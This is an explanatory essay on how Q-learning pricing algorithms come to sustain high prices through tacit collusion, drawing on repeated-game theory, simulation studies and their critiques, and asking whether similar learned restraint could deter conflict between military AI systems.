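# Tacit collusion among pricing algorithms as a model for deterrence between military AI systems

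## How rivals can restrain each other without an agreement

Tacit collusion happens when competing sellers keep prices high without any agreement or communication, because each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Deterrence prevents an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. The first term comes from economics and the second mostly from Cold War strategy, but they describe much the same situation, in which rivals who face each other repeatedly pass up an immediate gain from moving against each other because of how the other side would respond.

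In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found that pairs of simple learning programs in a simulated market settled on high prices, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. Armed forces are also building machine learning into their systems. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that combat could speed up until humans lose control over escalation. If pricing programs can learn not to undercut each other, perhaps opposing military systems could learn not to attack each other. This section first explains how restraint works between any two rivals.

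### Two sellers and one tempting price cut

Joseph Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) starts with two firms that simultaneously choose either a high price or a low one. If both choose high, each earns 3. If both choose low, each earns 2. If only one chooses low, it wins most of the customers and earns 4, while the other earns 1. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more by choosing the low price (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). So if the firms meet only once, both charge the low price and earn 2, even though both would earn 3 at the high price. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. In a market, the price at this equilibrium is the competitive price.

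Competing repeatedly changes the result only if the firms base their prices on what happened before. If a firm charges the high price no matter what, its rival has a reason to keep undercutting it. A firm can restrain its rival by making its future prices depend on current ones. Under the simplest such rule, which game theorists call the grim trigger, a firm charges the high price as long as both firms have done so, and permanently switches to the competitive price after any price cut.

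Whether that threat works depends on how much the firms care about the future. Economists measure this with the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one period later is worth now. At δ = 0.8, a dollar next period is worth 80 cents today, and a dollar two periods away is worth 64 cents. Let M be the profit per period from joint restraint, D the profit in the one period of undercutting, and N the profit under competition. A firm that keeps to the high price earns M for ever, which is worth M / (1 − δ) today. A firm that undercuts earns D once and N in every period afterwards. Restraint pays if

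M / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives M ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition for restraint:

δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N)

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating. The bottom is the drop from the payoff in the period of cheating to the payoff under punishment. The threshold rises with the gain from cheating and falls as the punishment gets harsher. With Harrington's numbers, the threshold is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or one half.

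The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated gives a more realistic case. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, offer products that differ a little, so a price cut draws away some of the rival's customers but not all of them. A seller's share of the potential customers depends on both prices and on the option of buying nothing:

share = e^((2 − own price)/0.25) / [e^((2 − own price)/0.25) + e^((2 − rival's price)/0.25) + 1]

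*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) rebuilds this market and puts the competitive price at about 1.473 and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, at about 1.925. The other figures here follow from the formula. At the competitive price, each seller serves about 47 percent of potential customers and earns N = 0.223 per period. At the monopoly price, each serves only about 36 percent but earns M = 0.338. If one seller stays at 1.925 and the other picks its best reply, a price of about 1.66, the undercutter's share rises to about 62 percent and its profit to D = 0.412. The other seller's profit falls to about 0.20, less than it would earn at the competitive price.

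The threshold is therefore (0.412 − 0.338) / (0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39 (Calvano and colleagues give it as about 40 percent). Their programs used a discount factor of 0.95, far above the threshold. At 0.95, the cheat gains 0.074 once and then loses about 0.115 in every later period. Those losses are worth about 2.2 today, nearly thirty times the gain. Punishment doesn't need to be permanent here, because a single period at the competitive price would already cost the cheat 0.109 in today's terms, more than it gained.

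The discount factor δ reflects both a side's patience and the chance that the relationship continues, so a side that doubts it will still exist next month has a low δ however patient its leaders are. A known end date makes restraint even harder. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, recall the classic result that in a game like Harrington's with a fixed last round, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. In the last round neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. That gives them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. (They add that in experiments people often cooperate anyway when the end is far off.) Extra rivals also make restraint harder. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* derives the same kind of threshold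 for a textbook market where firms choose how much to produce, and shows that it rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows.

### How harsh, and for how long

The idea of punishing a price cut with a permanent return to competition goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). As Fudenberg and Maskin restate his result, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The threat is credible because once each seller expects the other to charge the competitive price, charging it too is the best thing to do. But one price cut, even a mistaken one, ends the arrangement for good, and the punishment can never hurt more than ordinary competition does.

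*Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (Abreu, 1986) showed that the most effective punishment, when all firms share it equally, has a stick-and-carrot form, with a brief spell of very low profits followed by a return to cooperation. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare works through, the firms respond to a deviation by flooding the market for one period until the price falls to zero, and then go back to the monopoly output. Flooding the market also hurts the punishers, who would rather skip it. The rule therefore treats skipping as a new deviation, punished by another bad period, so the firms get back to high profits soonest by carrying out the punishment.

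The harsher the punishment, the less patience is needed. If punishment in the simulated duopoly could be so severe that a cheating firm's whole future was worth nothing to it, counting both the punishment and the recovery, N would drop out of the condition and the threshold would fall from 0.39 to 0.074 / 0.412, or about 0.18. The MIT chapter also lets the price war run for several periods instead of one, and finds that the best long war needs exactly as much patience as the best short one, so a more severe punishment can replace a longer one.

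For the threat of punishment to restrain rivals in practice, the punishers must want to punish, as Fudenberg and Maskin point out. A threat does not deter a rival who realizes that whoever made it would rather not carry it out. Strategists call this the problem of credibility.

Such rules can spread without anyone reasoning them out. Harrington describes a 2005 simulation by Hanaki and three co-authors in which artificial agents, matched in pairs, chose from 26 very simple pricing rules. Each agent became more likely to pick a rule that had earned well before. Four rules came out far ahead: the grim trigger, a rule that punishes for one period, tit-for-tat (which copies the rival's last price), and a rule that charges the low price until the rival retaliates. All four start with the high price and respond to a price cut, and three can return to the high price afterward.

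Harrington distinguishes high prices from collusion, which is the scheme of reward and punishment that sustains them. Prices can also be high for other reasons, such as sellers never having discovered that undercutting is profitable. Similarly, two armed rivals may leave each other alone because each fears retaliation or because neither has ever had a reason to attack, and the two cases look identical from the outside.

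### Many stable outcomes, and no rule for choosing

A discount factor above the threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. The general result is known as the folk theorem. Any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than its floor can arise in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, provided the players are patient enough. A player's floor is the lowest payoff its opponents can force on it when it defends itself as well as it can. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games this holds even when every threat has to be credible.

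That set is very large. In the duopoly, patient sellers could settle at 1.925, at 1.7, or on a lopsided arrangement in which one earns more than the other. They could also charge 1.473 forever, since permanent competition is an equilibrium too. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these over another. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that a game's only equilibrium is the only prediction rational players could all believe, but when a game has many equilibria, this argument doesn't identify which one to expect. In his example, two players each get 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets nothing. Both pairings are stable. Two players stuck in the aggressive pairing know that the friendly one is better, but neither can get there alone.

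The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), without a mathematical model, that people settle on whatever stands out to both of them, which he called a focal point. He asked an informal sample to divide $100 with a partner they could not talk to, with both getting nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six out of 40 asked for $50. In another puzzle, two commanders who cannot communicate must each send troops to occupy a line on a map. Each wants as much ground as possible but also wants to avoid a battle, so each has to guess which line the other will expect him to choose.

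Schelling called this tacit bargaining, meaning bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible. He thought it essential to limited war, because enemies who want to keep a war small can seldom negotiate its limits directly. It depends more on imagination and shared culture than on logic, and he suspected that poets might do better at it than logicians. Programs that learn by trial and error start with neither imagination nor shared culture, so chance events in their training must determine which of the many stable outcomes they reach.

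### From price wars to deterrence

Schelling's book also connects markets with military conflict. He saw most conflicts as bargaining situations, in which each side's success depends on what the other decides to do. He listed price wars with strikes, boycotts and extortion as threats that would damage both sides, and he described a theory of deterrence as a theory of the skilful non-use of military force.

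Several of his points about threats match the theory of collusion. A threat has to be credible, and its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would harm the side making it, as with Abreu's stick. A threat of destruction also works only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an opponent who complies, because an enemy who expects an attack either way has no reason to hold back. In a market, the prospect of going back to high prices serves as that promise.

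Tacit collusion fits military rivalry less well when it comes to what the rivals want. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes several ways of modelling conflict. One body of work treats an attack as defection in a repeated game like Harrington's, where each side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. In the security dilemma, a normal state prefers peace as long as the other side keeps it, and attacks only out of fear that the opponent is about to. In the paper's deterrence model, only one side is tempted to attack, and the other threatens to retaliate. Tacit collusion corresponds to the first of these. Where states attack out of fear, stronger threats may make an attack more likely. Schelling also recognised that a side able to disarm its enemy by surprise may drive that enemy to strike first.

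The largest difference between markets and wars is that a surprise attack can destroy an army's ability to punish the attacker. A seller that loses customers to an undercutter can still cut its own price the next morning, so the formula assumes that punishment is possible. According to the Belfer Center's *Schelling helped stop Cold War turning very hot*, Schelling held that the power to strike back after being hit first is the key to deterrence, which makes protecting weapons more important for peace than protecting people. If the victim cannot retaliate, N in the condition above is no longer a punishment, and no amount of patience can sustain restraint.

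### The quiet trenches

Armed opponents have restrained each other without any agreement between their governments. The case scholars cite most often is from the Western Front in the First World War. In many sectors, soldiers in facing trenches stopped trying to kill each other for long periods, against their commanders' orders, a practice they called "live and let live". The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), took the case from a history by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had studied diaries, letters and reminiscences from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

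Axelrod read the trench truces of the First World War as a repeated game. The same small units faced each other for weeks, so each had something to lose. Each also knew that the other could hurt it badly, for instance by shelling the roads that brought up its food. Artillery crews fired at the same spots at the same hours, which satisfied headquarters and let the enemy know when to keep away. Snipers shot holes in the walls of empty cottages to show what they could do, since a side that never fires gives the other no evidence that it still can.

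Regular troop rotation threatened the truces, because a battalion new to the line had no history with the men opposite. Outgoing units often solved this problem by explaining the local understanding to their replacements. Raids did the lasting damage. When headquarters ordered small parties to attack the enemy's trenches, the men could not fake a raid as they could fake shellfire, because it had to produce prisoners or casualties, which commanders could check. Each raid gave the other side a reason for revenge, and neither side could count on the other's restraint any longer.

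A post at Good Authority, a political science site, argues that Axelrod misapplied the prisoner's dilemma to the trenches, and notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the point in a 1986 review. The restraint condition requires D to be larger than M, which means a soldier must gain something by shooting at an enemy who is leaving him alone. That may have been true for the army as a whole, but it is much less obvious for a tired private who would expose himself by firing. If he gained nothing by shooting, no threat is needed to explain why he held his fire.

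Kazuo Seiyama's *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?* (2018) points out that snipers and artillery did attack from time to time and the other side did retaliate, yet the exchanges stayed under control. This does not fit tit-for-tat, Axelrod's favourite strategy, because two sides that strictly copied each other would keep trading shots indefinitely. It looks more like limited punishment followed by forgiveness, which is closer to Abreu's work.

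The trench truces are good evidence that enemies can hold back tacitly, but weaker evidence about why they do. The same restraint may not arise between machines, because the soldiers kept the truces in order to stay alive, and did so by disobeying orders. CNAS considers people's willingness to set aside an order that no longer makes sense a safeguard against escalation, and notes that an autonomous system will just follow its programming. A military program also has no stake in its own survival unless its designers give it one, so its payoffs are whatever they choose to reward.

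### What corresponds to what

The comparison between markets and conflicts rests on a handful of matches, and none of them is exact.

| In a market | In a conflict | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| High price kept by both sellers | Mutual restraint | Sellers share a profit; enemies may share only the avoidance of losses |
| Price cut | Attack | A price cut takes customers for a while; an attack can remove the power to answer |
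| Price war | Retaliation | Sellers can end a price war by raising prices; destruction is permanent |
| Public price | Observed military act | A rival can read a posted price exactly; the author or purpose of an act may be unclear |
| Discount factor | Value placed on later peace, and the chance of being there for it | An attack can itself shorten the future |

The row on public prices relies on the strong assumption that each program sees exactly what the other charged in the last period, as it does in the simulated duopoly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress that whether cooperation can last in a repeated game depends on the precision of monitoring as well as the discount factor. Military signals are usually much noisier than prices on a website.

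Nobody seems to have compared colluding pricing programs with mutually deterring military AI at any length, though separate work covers parts of the comparison. Schelling put price wars and military threats under one theory in 1960, decades before sellers or armies had software that could learn. Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply repeated games, which economists also use to study cartels, to conflict between states. The CNAS analysts cover machine-speed escalation and mention that the United States and the Soviet Union appear to have shown tacit restraint over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. The experiments on learning programs have mostly been done in economics, where the worry is that rivals will restrain each other too easily.

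## Two learning programs that kept prices high

In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had learning programs compete over how much to produce. The programs held output down, which keeps prices up. They held it down even more when they had no memory of past moves, although a program without memory cannot punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues, who recount that study, suspected that its programs had failed to find their best strategy. They designed their own experiment to distinguish such mistakes from collusion in Harrington's sense. The distinction also matters for weapons, because a system that holds back only by mistake may later learn that attacking is to its advantage.

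### What each program has to go on

The market is the duopoly described earlier, whose share formula economists call logit demand, and the discount factor is again 0.95. Each program picks from 15 prices, spaced about 0.039 apart, from 1.428 (just below the competitive price) to 1.970 (just above the monopoly price). Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate these values in *Artificial Collusion*, a critical re-examination of the experiment.

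Before each choice, a program receives only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It has no information about the demand formula or the rival's costs. It uses a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table with one row for each situation and one column for each price, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total discounted profit the program will earn if it charges that price in that situation and chooses the best prices afterwards. When the program isn't experimenting, it charges the price with the highest Q-value in the current row.

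Such a table can contain a threat that no one programmed. Suppose the highest estimate is for a price of 1.78 in the row where both sellers last charged 1.78, and for 1.54 in the row where the rival undercut to 1.58. The program then keeps charging 1.78 as long as the rival does, and lowers its price to 1.54 if the rival cuts to 1.58.

### How the estimates change

After each period the program corrects the single cell it has just used:

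new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the situation, a is the price charged, π is the profit earned, and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term is the highest estimate in the row for s′, multiplied by the discount factor δ. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, α is 0.15.

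Suppose the cell for a certain price cut holds 6.40, the cut earns 0.35, and the best estimate in the next row is 6.00. The new value is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 6.35. The cut earned more than the roughly 0.32 that a seller typically earned in the finished sessions, but its estimate fell because it led to a situation with lower expected future profits. The rival responds one period after the cut, so its response first lowers the values in the row that follows a cut, and only later the value of cutting itself.

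To fill in the table, a program has to try prices that look bad. In period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where β sets how fast this probability falls. With β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, every choice is random at the start, 37 percent are random after 250,000 periods, and about 2 percent are after a million. Each program makes about 250,000 random choices in total, enough to reach each cell about 20 times through those choices alone.

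Under certain conditions, a single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment will learn the best possible policy. Two programs that learn against each other have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the other's environment. The researchers therefore had to run the programs to find out what they would learn.

### Where the programs ended up

The experiment ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. A session ended once the preferred price in every one of the 225 situations had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions met this condition. With both parameters at the middle of their range (α = 0.125, β = 10⁻⁵), sessions took 850,000 periods on average. With other combinations, they took from about 400,000 to several million.

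The researchers measured each seller's profit above the competitive level as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. That share was between 70 and 90 percent across all the settings and 85 percent in the main experiment, where each seller earned about 0.32 per period instead of the competitive 0.22.

The programs reached those profits in different ways. In 28 percent of the main sessions they settled permanently on the same price, and in 37 percent they settled on two different prices. In the rest, prices ended in a repeating cycle, usually two periods long. When both programs charged the same price, it was most often 1.78 but ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. Many outcomes were stable, as the folk theorem would suggest.

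The researchers then checked each program for mistakes by comparing its finished policy with the best possible policy against its rival's. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing a best reply in the situations that actually came up. Across all sessions, the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 percent, and some of that loss arose because the ideal price fell between two of the 15 available prices.

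The programs did worse in situations that normal play never reaches, such as the aftermath of a price cut. Very few pairs had a best reply in all 225 situations, though the average loss was still under 2 percent. So most of these threats are not fully credible in Fudenberg and Maskin's sense, because the punisher could often have done slightly better by responding differently. But a program that has stopped learning cannot abandon the punishment, because it charges whatever price has the highest estimate in the row, even if the estimate is off.

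### The forced price cut

To see whether a price cut would pay, the researchers waited until a pair had settled, then took control of one program for a single period and made it undercut. The sessions that had settled at 1.78 show what happened next. (The profits below follow from the demand formula.)

Before the cut, each seller charges 1.78 and earns 0.322. The researchers then force one of them down to 1.58, close to the price that would earn it the most while its rival charges 1.78. The rival still charges 1.78 because it bases its price on the previous period. The seller that cut its price earns about 0.353, a gain of roughly 10 percent, while its rival's profit drops by a third to 0.217.

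In the following period both programs set their own prices again. The rival cuts its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The cheating program charges about 1.55 instead of returning to 1.78, and earns only 0.25. Both prices then climb, and in most sessions they are back where they started after five to seven periods.

Over the whole episode, the algorithm that cuts its price loses 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit. A profit of 0.322 per period forever is worth about 6.4 at this discount factor, so the loss is 0.19 to 0.26, or six to eight times the initial gain from the cut. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers also tried every other possible price cut, and almost all of them were unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 newly trained pairs and saw the same pattern, with prices recovering in 4.7 periods on average.

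None of the programs learned the grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that during training one of the two would eventually have picked a low price at random, and both would then have been stuck in a price war until more random choices freed them. Only policies that could recover from accidents did well. The result looks more like Abreu's stick and carrot, though the punishment is milder than it could be (1.54 is still above the competitive price of 1.473) and prices recover gradually. In 92 percent of sessions the programs returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 situations, including those in which both had cut prices at once.

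### Why the authors call it punishment

Calvano and colleagues use small price cuts to argue that the fall and recovery in prices reflects retaliation, not just a system settling after a disturbance. When one program is at 1.78 and the researchers push the other down only to 1.74, the first still drops to about 1.54. The program that was pushed down then cuts further, to about 1.55, although its rival's last price was still high. If the system were merely drifting back to its usual prices, neither price should fall below 1.74. The second program's further cut makes sense if its table already reflects the price war that usually follows.

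Harsher punishment also went with higher profit. Across the 10,000 settings, the correlation between the size of the rival's price cut and the profit gain was 0.76. Part of this may be arithmetic, because the rival tends to drop its price to between 1.5 and 1.6 wherever it started, so a higher starting price means a bigger percentage cut.

The best evidence that punishment kept prices high comes from removing the conditions it needs. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not respond to a rival's past prices, the profit gain was only slightly above the 12 percent that competitive sellers would show just from rounding their price up to the next one available. Making the programs short-sighted had a similar effect. With the discount factor at 0.35, a little below the threshold of about 0.39 for sustaining the monopoly price with a grim trigger, the gain fell from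 85 to 16 percent. Contrary to the theory, the gain rose slightly when the discount factor fell further. The researchers attribute this to the update formula, in which a lower discount factor also gives new experience more weight relative to old.

The programs therefore need both memory and a stake in future profits to keep prices high, as they would if threats were holding prices up. Den Boer and colleagues still dispute the conclusion, because they find that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern after a forced price cut.

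### More sellers, unequal sellers and bad luck

Two identical sellers in an unchanging market are an easy case, so Calvano and colleagues added several complications, one at a time.

| Market | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Random demand, moderate swings | 80% |
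| Random demand, larger swings | 70% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

In early laboratory experiments, people often colluded when there were two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four. The programs' profits fell more slowly as sellers were added. Some of the fall probably occurred because the programs had too little practice. The table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, but the programs experimented no more than before. When three programs were allowed to experiment more, the gain rose to nearly 75 percent.

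Unequal costs did little to weaken collusion either. In the most lopsided case, the low-cost seller would have had 72 percent of the sales under competition, and the pair still reached 71 percent of the gap. The less efficient seller got a disproportionately large share of the extra profit. A weaker rival can therefore do well under tacit restraint, as long as it can still hurt the stronger one.

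In the random-demand runs, demand took one of three levels each period, and the programs had to set prices without knowing which. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye 2025), a third party told the programs the level beforehand, and with a high discount factor they charged the same high price at every level. In both studies the shocks affected the whole market. Calvano and colleagues had not yet tested shocks to one firm's own costs or demand, where a rival that sees a price cut can't tell whether the firm is cheating or responding to a shock.

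The programs had the most trouble when a competitor repeatedly entered and left the market, even though it stayed for an average of 1,000 periods or more each time. Both programs played best replies in fewer than 10 percent of those sessions. Punishments for price cuts became mild, and a sizeable fraction of the cuts were profitable.

### Taking turns

Calvano and colleagues have both sellers set prices simultaneously. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, has them take turns, which he considers more realistic because two firms' programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same time. Each price lasts two periods, and a program bases its next price only on the rival's current one. The products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets all the customers and has far more to gain immediately from undercutting than in Calvano and colleagues' market.

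With seven possible prices, 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and 241 of those reached the highest joint profit. In those 241 runs, he then forced one program to cut its price. This set off a downward price spiral in which that program lost more than it had gained from the cut, and within a few periods the price returned to its earlier level. In each run the price recovered in a single jump, although the average across runs shows a gradual rise.

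With 25 possible prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. The programs usually undercut each other step by step until one of them jumped back to a high price and the slide began again. The same program always raised its price first and lost customers to the other. Average profits stayed above the competitive level, but this is far from stable restraint. If the price cuts were military moves, the two sides would repeatedly escalate in small steps and depend on the same side to back down each time.

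### What the learning took

At one price change per hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Q-learning is slow partly because it updates one cell at a time and treats the 15 prices as unrelated labels, so updating the estimate for a price of 1.54 doesn't improve the estimate for 1.58.

Den Boer and colleagues found a deeper reason in a version of the market with only two prices. As long as a rival chooses mostly at random, its next price hardly depends on what anyone did before, so there is nothing to gain from rewarding or punishing it. The grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the share of random choices falls below about 52 percent. A more forgiving policy, which charges the high price after both sellers charged the same price and the low price otherwise, becomes one only below 29 percent. By then, most programs have learned to charge the low price. Before they can learn the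 forgiving policy, both must pick the high price at random in the same period, usually several times and not too far apart. The chance of both doing so in any one period is about 2 percent when the policy first becomes possible, and it keeps shrinking. The programs therefore need many random choices to fill in their tables, but must nearly stop making them before high prices can last.

Newer methods are faster but less dependable. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested neural-network programs in the same market. These programs treat prices as a continuous scale, so each experience also informs their estimates for nearby prices, and they experiment most where they are least certain. They needed about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years at one per hour. However, the profit gain averaged only about 30 percent, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in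 only 36 percent of his tests, though the gain from cutting was typically tiny in the rest. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in 2026 concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's goals.

Sellers lose money and time when their programs learn slowly. With weapons, the first problem would be the random choices. Nine of the 15 possible prices are below 1.78, so about 150,000 of each program's 250,000 random choices are cuts from that price. If those cuts were attacks, each side would have to launch and suffer a great many to learn not to attack. Even a disastrous outcome wouldn't stop the experimenting, because random choices ignore the table. A program that already gave an attack the worst possible estimate would still launch one whenever the random draw selected it.

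The mild penalties matter just as much. An undercut seller in these simulations loses a third of its profit for one period and can still choose any of the 15 prices in the next. If a single price cut could instead drive the rival out for good, the survivor would charge about 1.80 under the same demand formula and earn 0.552 in every later period, compared with 0.338 for each of two sellers at the monopoly price. The restraint condition would then fail at any discount factor. Q-learning would respond without any change to its update formula. The row for the state after the cut would hold higher values, which would raise the estimate for cutting, and the program would learn to cut before its rival did.

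If both sides could destroy each other, nobody would survive to use the lesson. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, note that nearly all learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. In their example, a learner must choose between two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. It cannot tell which is which without trying one, and it gets only one try. They name autonomous weapons among the systems that should not learn by trying everything.

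Military systems could be trained in simulation, where an attack destroys nothing. Calvano and colleagues note that one of their sessions takes only a few seconds of computing time, and they assume that firms would also train pricing programs in simulation. Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general system will still meet real-world situations that its training did not include. In deterrence, the most likely such situation is facing the opponent's system, because a rival state will not hand it over for training. When Calvano and colleagues paired their trained programs with new partners, the profit gain initially fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent.

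## Does the learned punishment really deter?

A program that has learned to punish price cuts should be able to punish them whoever makes them, so if punishment kept prices high, it is odd that profits collapsed when the programs got new partners. To investigate, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso separated learning from testing. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' market for two million periods each, then froze the tables. A frozen program learns nothing and never picks a price at random, so anything it does in a test comes from its training. An army that trained a system in simulation and fielded it unchanged would be relying on the same kind of frozen policy.

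They also measured collusion differently. Calvano and colleagues used profits, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used prices:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and their pairs averaged 0.67. At that level, both sellers charge about 1.78 and earn 0.322 each, which is about 87 percent of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. This is nearly the same as the 85 percent that Calvano and colleagues found. Profit levels off near the monopoly price, so the last third of the price increase adds little. Researchers agree that the programs keep prices high but disagree about why.

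### One cut fails, but a longer plan pays

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92 percent). On average, the cheating seller gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in later periods, in present value.

In that test, however, the seller cuts its price once and then goes back to its own table, which takes it into the price war along with its rival. A seller out to exploit the rival would choose all its later prices too. The rival's table is frozen, so its next price depends only on the last two prices. The cheat therefore faces 225 possible situations, each with a fixed response from the rival, and can compute the most profitable sequence of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 programs using dynamic programming, which calculates the value of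 each situation assuming every later choice is the best one. The best plan earned 17.5 percent more on average than the program's usual play, and 93.7 percent more in the most extreme case. Only 124 programs were already doing as well as they could, and only one pair consisted of two such programs.

A 17.5 percent gain on a typical discounted profit of 6.4 is about 1.1, some thirty times the immediate gain from a single price cut. It is also more than a seller could gain just by escaping punishment. If two sellers have settled at 1.78 and one never reacts, the other can undercut it forever and earn 0.355 per period, only 10 percent more than before. Pairs with unequal prices account for some of the difference, because the more expensive seller has more to gain. But many of the best plans probably also exploit rows in the rival's table that hold high prices only because the program rarely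 visited them in training. A seller that can identify these rows can steer the rival into one, undercut it, and repeat this.

This result seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who put the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2 percent and concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit a settled program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think both figures can be right. They read the 2020 procedure as measuring what a program could gain by changing one price on its usual path and then following its own table again. A program can pass that check and still lose to a plan that changes several prices in a row.

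Their main pairs also trained under slightly different rules, with a fixed number of periods and regular restarts. When they trained five more pairs under the original rule, which ends a session only when the policies have stopped changing, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average. Fuller training seems to shrink the gain without removing it, though five pairs are too few to estimate by how much.

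Den Boer and colleagues had already shown, in their two-price market, that a price cut can look punished even when the firms' policies are not an equilibrium. In their example, each firm charges the low price only after a period in which firm A alone charged it. If someone forces A to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A earns 0.368 and then 0.223, instead of 0.338 twice, so the cut doesn't pay. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But forcing only A to cut would not reveal that A never responds when B cuts its price. B could therefore undercut A forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338.

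Den Boer and colleagues could check every possible pair of policies because they used only two prices. With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed best replies only to the tables that training had produced.

### A price rise gets the same response

Punishment should follow price cuts, which hurt the rival, but Epivent and Lambin's *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (2024) found that price rises set off price wars too. It also found programs that had settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised moves away from them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the response to price rises by forcing one seller up to the monopoly price for a single period. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the other seller cut its price from about 1.78 to 1.51, although the rise had only sent it more customers. Prices then recovered just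 as they do after a cut.

When both tables are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually settle or repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of trained tables (89 percent), every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so prices will return there after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for trained tables. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but a return by itself is weak evidence of a punishment rule.

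Prices fall well below where they started even after a forced rise. They seem to drop before recovering whatever the disturbance was. This weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that the further fall in prices after a small cut is a sign of retaliation.

An indiscriminate response can still deter. Epivent and Lambin accept that a rule punishing every departure can be part of an equilibrium, although human cartels are not known to behave that way. Deterrence depends on whether a side gains by moving against its rival, so the 17.5 percent gain is stronger evidence than the response to price rises.

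Between armed forces, an indiscriminate response would be dangerous for another reason. A government trying to calm a crisis may pull back some forces in the hope that the other side does the same. A system with a policy like these could respond to the withdrawal as if it were an attack.

### An opponent that really does punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the trained programs would be deterred by a genuine threat. They paired each one with a scripted opponent that played the grim trigger, and started both at cooperative prices, so the program only had to keep its price unchanged to avoid punishment. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 programs (77 percent) had undercut the opponent and set off permanent punishment. Some of these programs may have been returning to the prices they had settled on in training, which were not necessarily the test's starting prices.

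Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing policies by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, in a table with the same 225 rows as the trained programs used. Both worked as intended, so the table was large enough to hold such a rule, but training didn't produce one.

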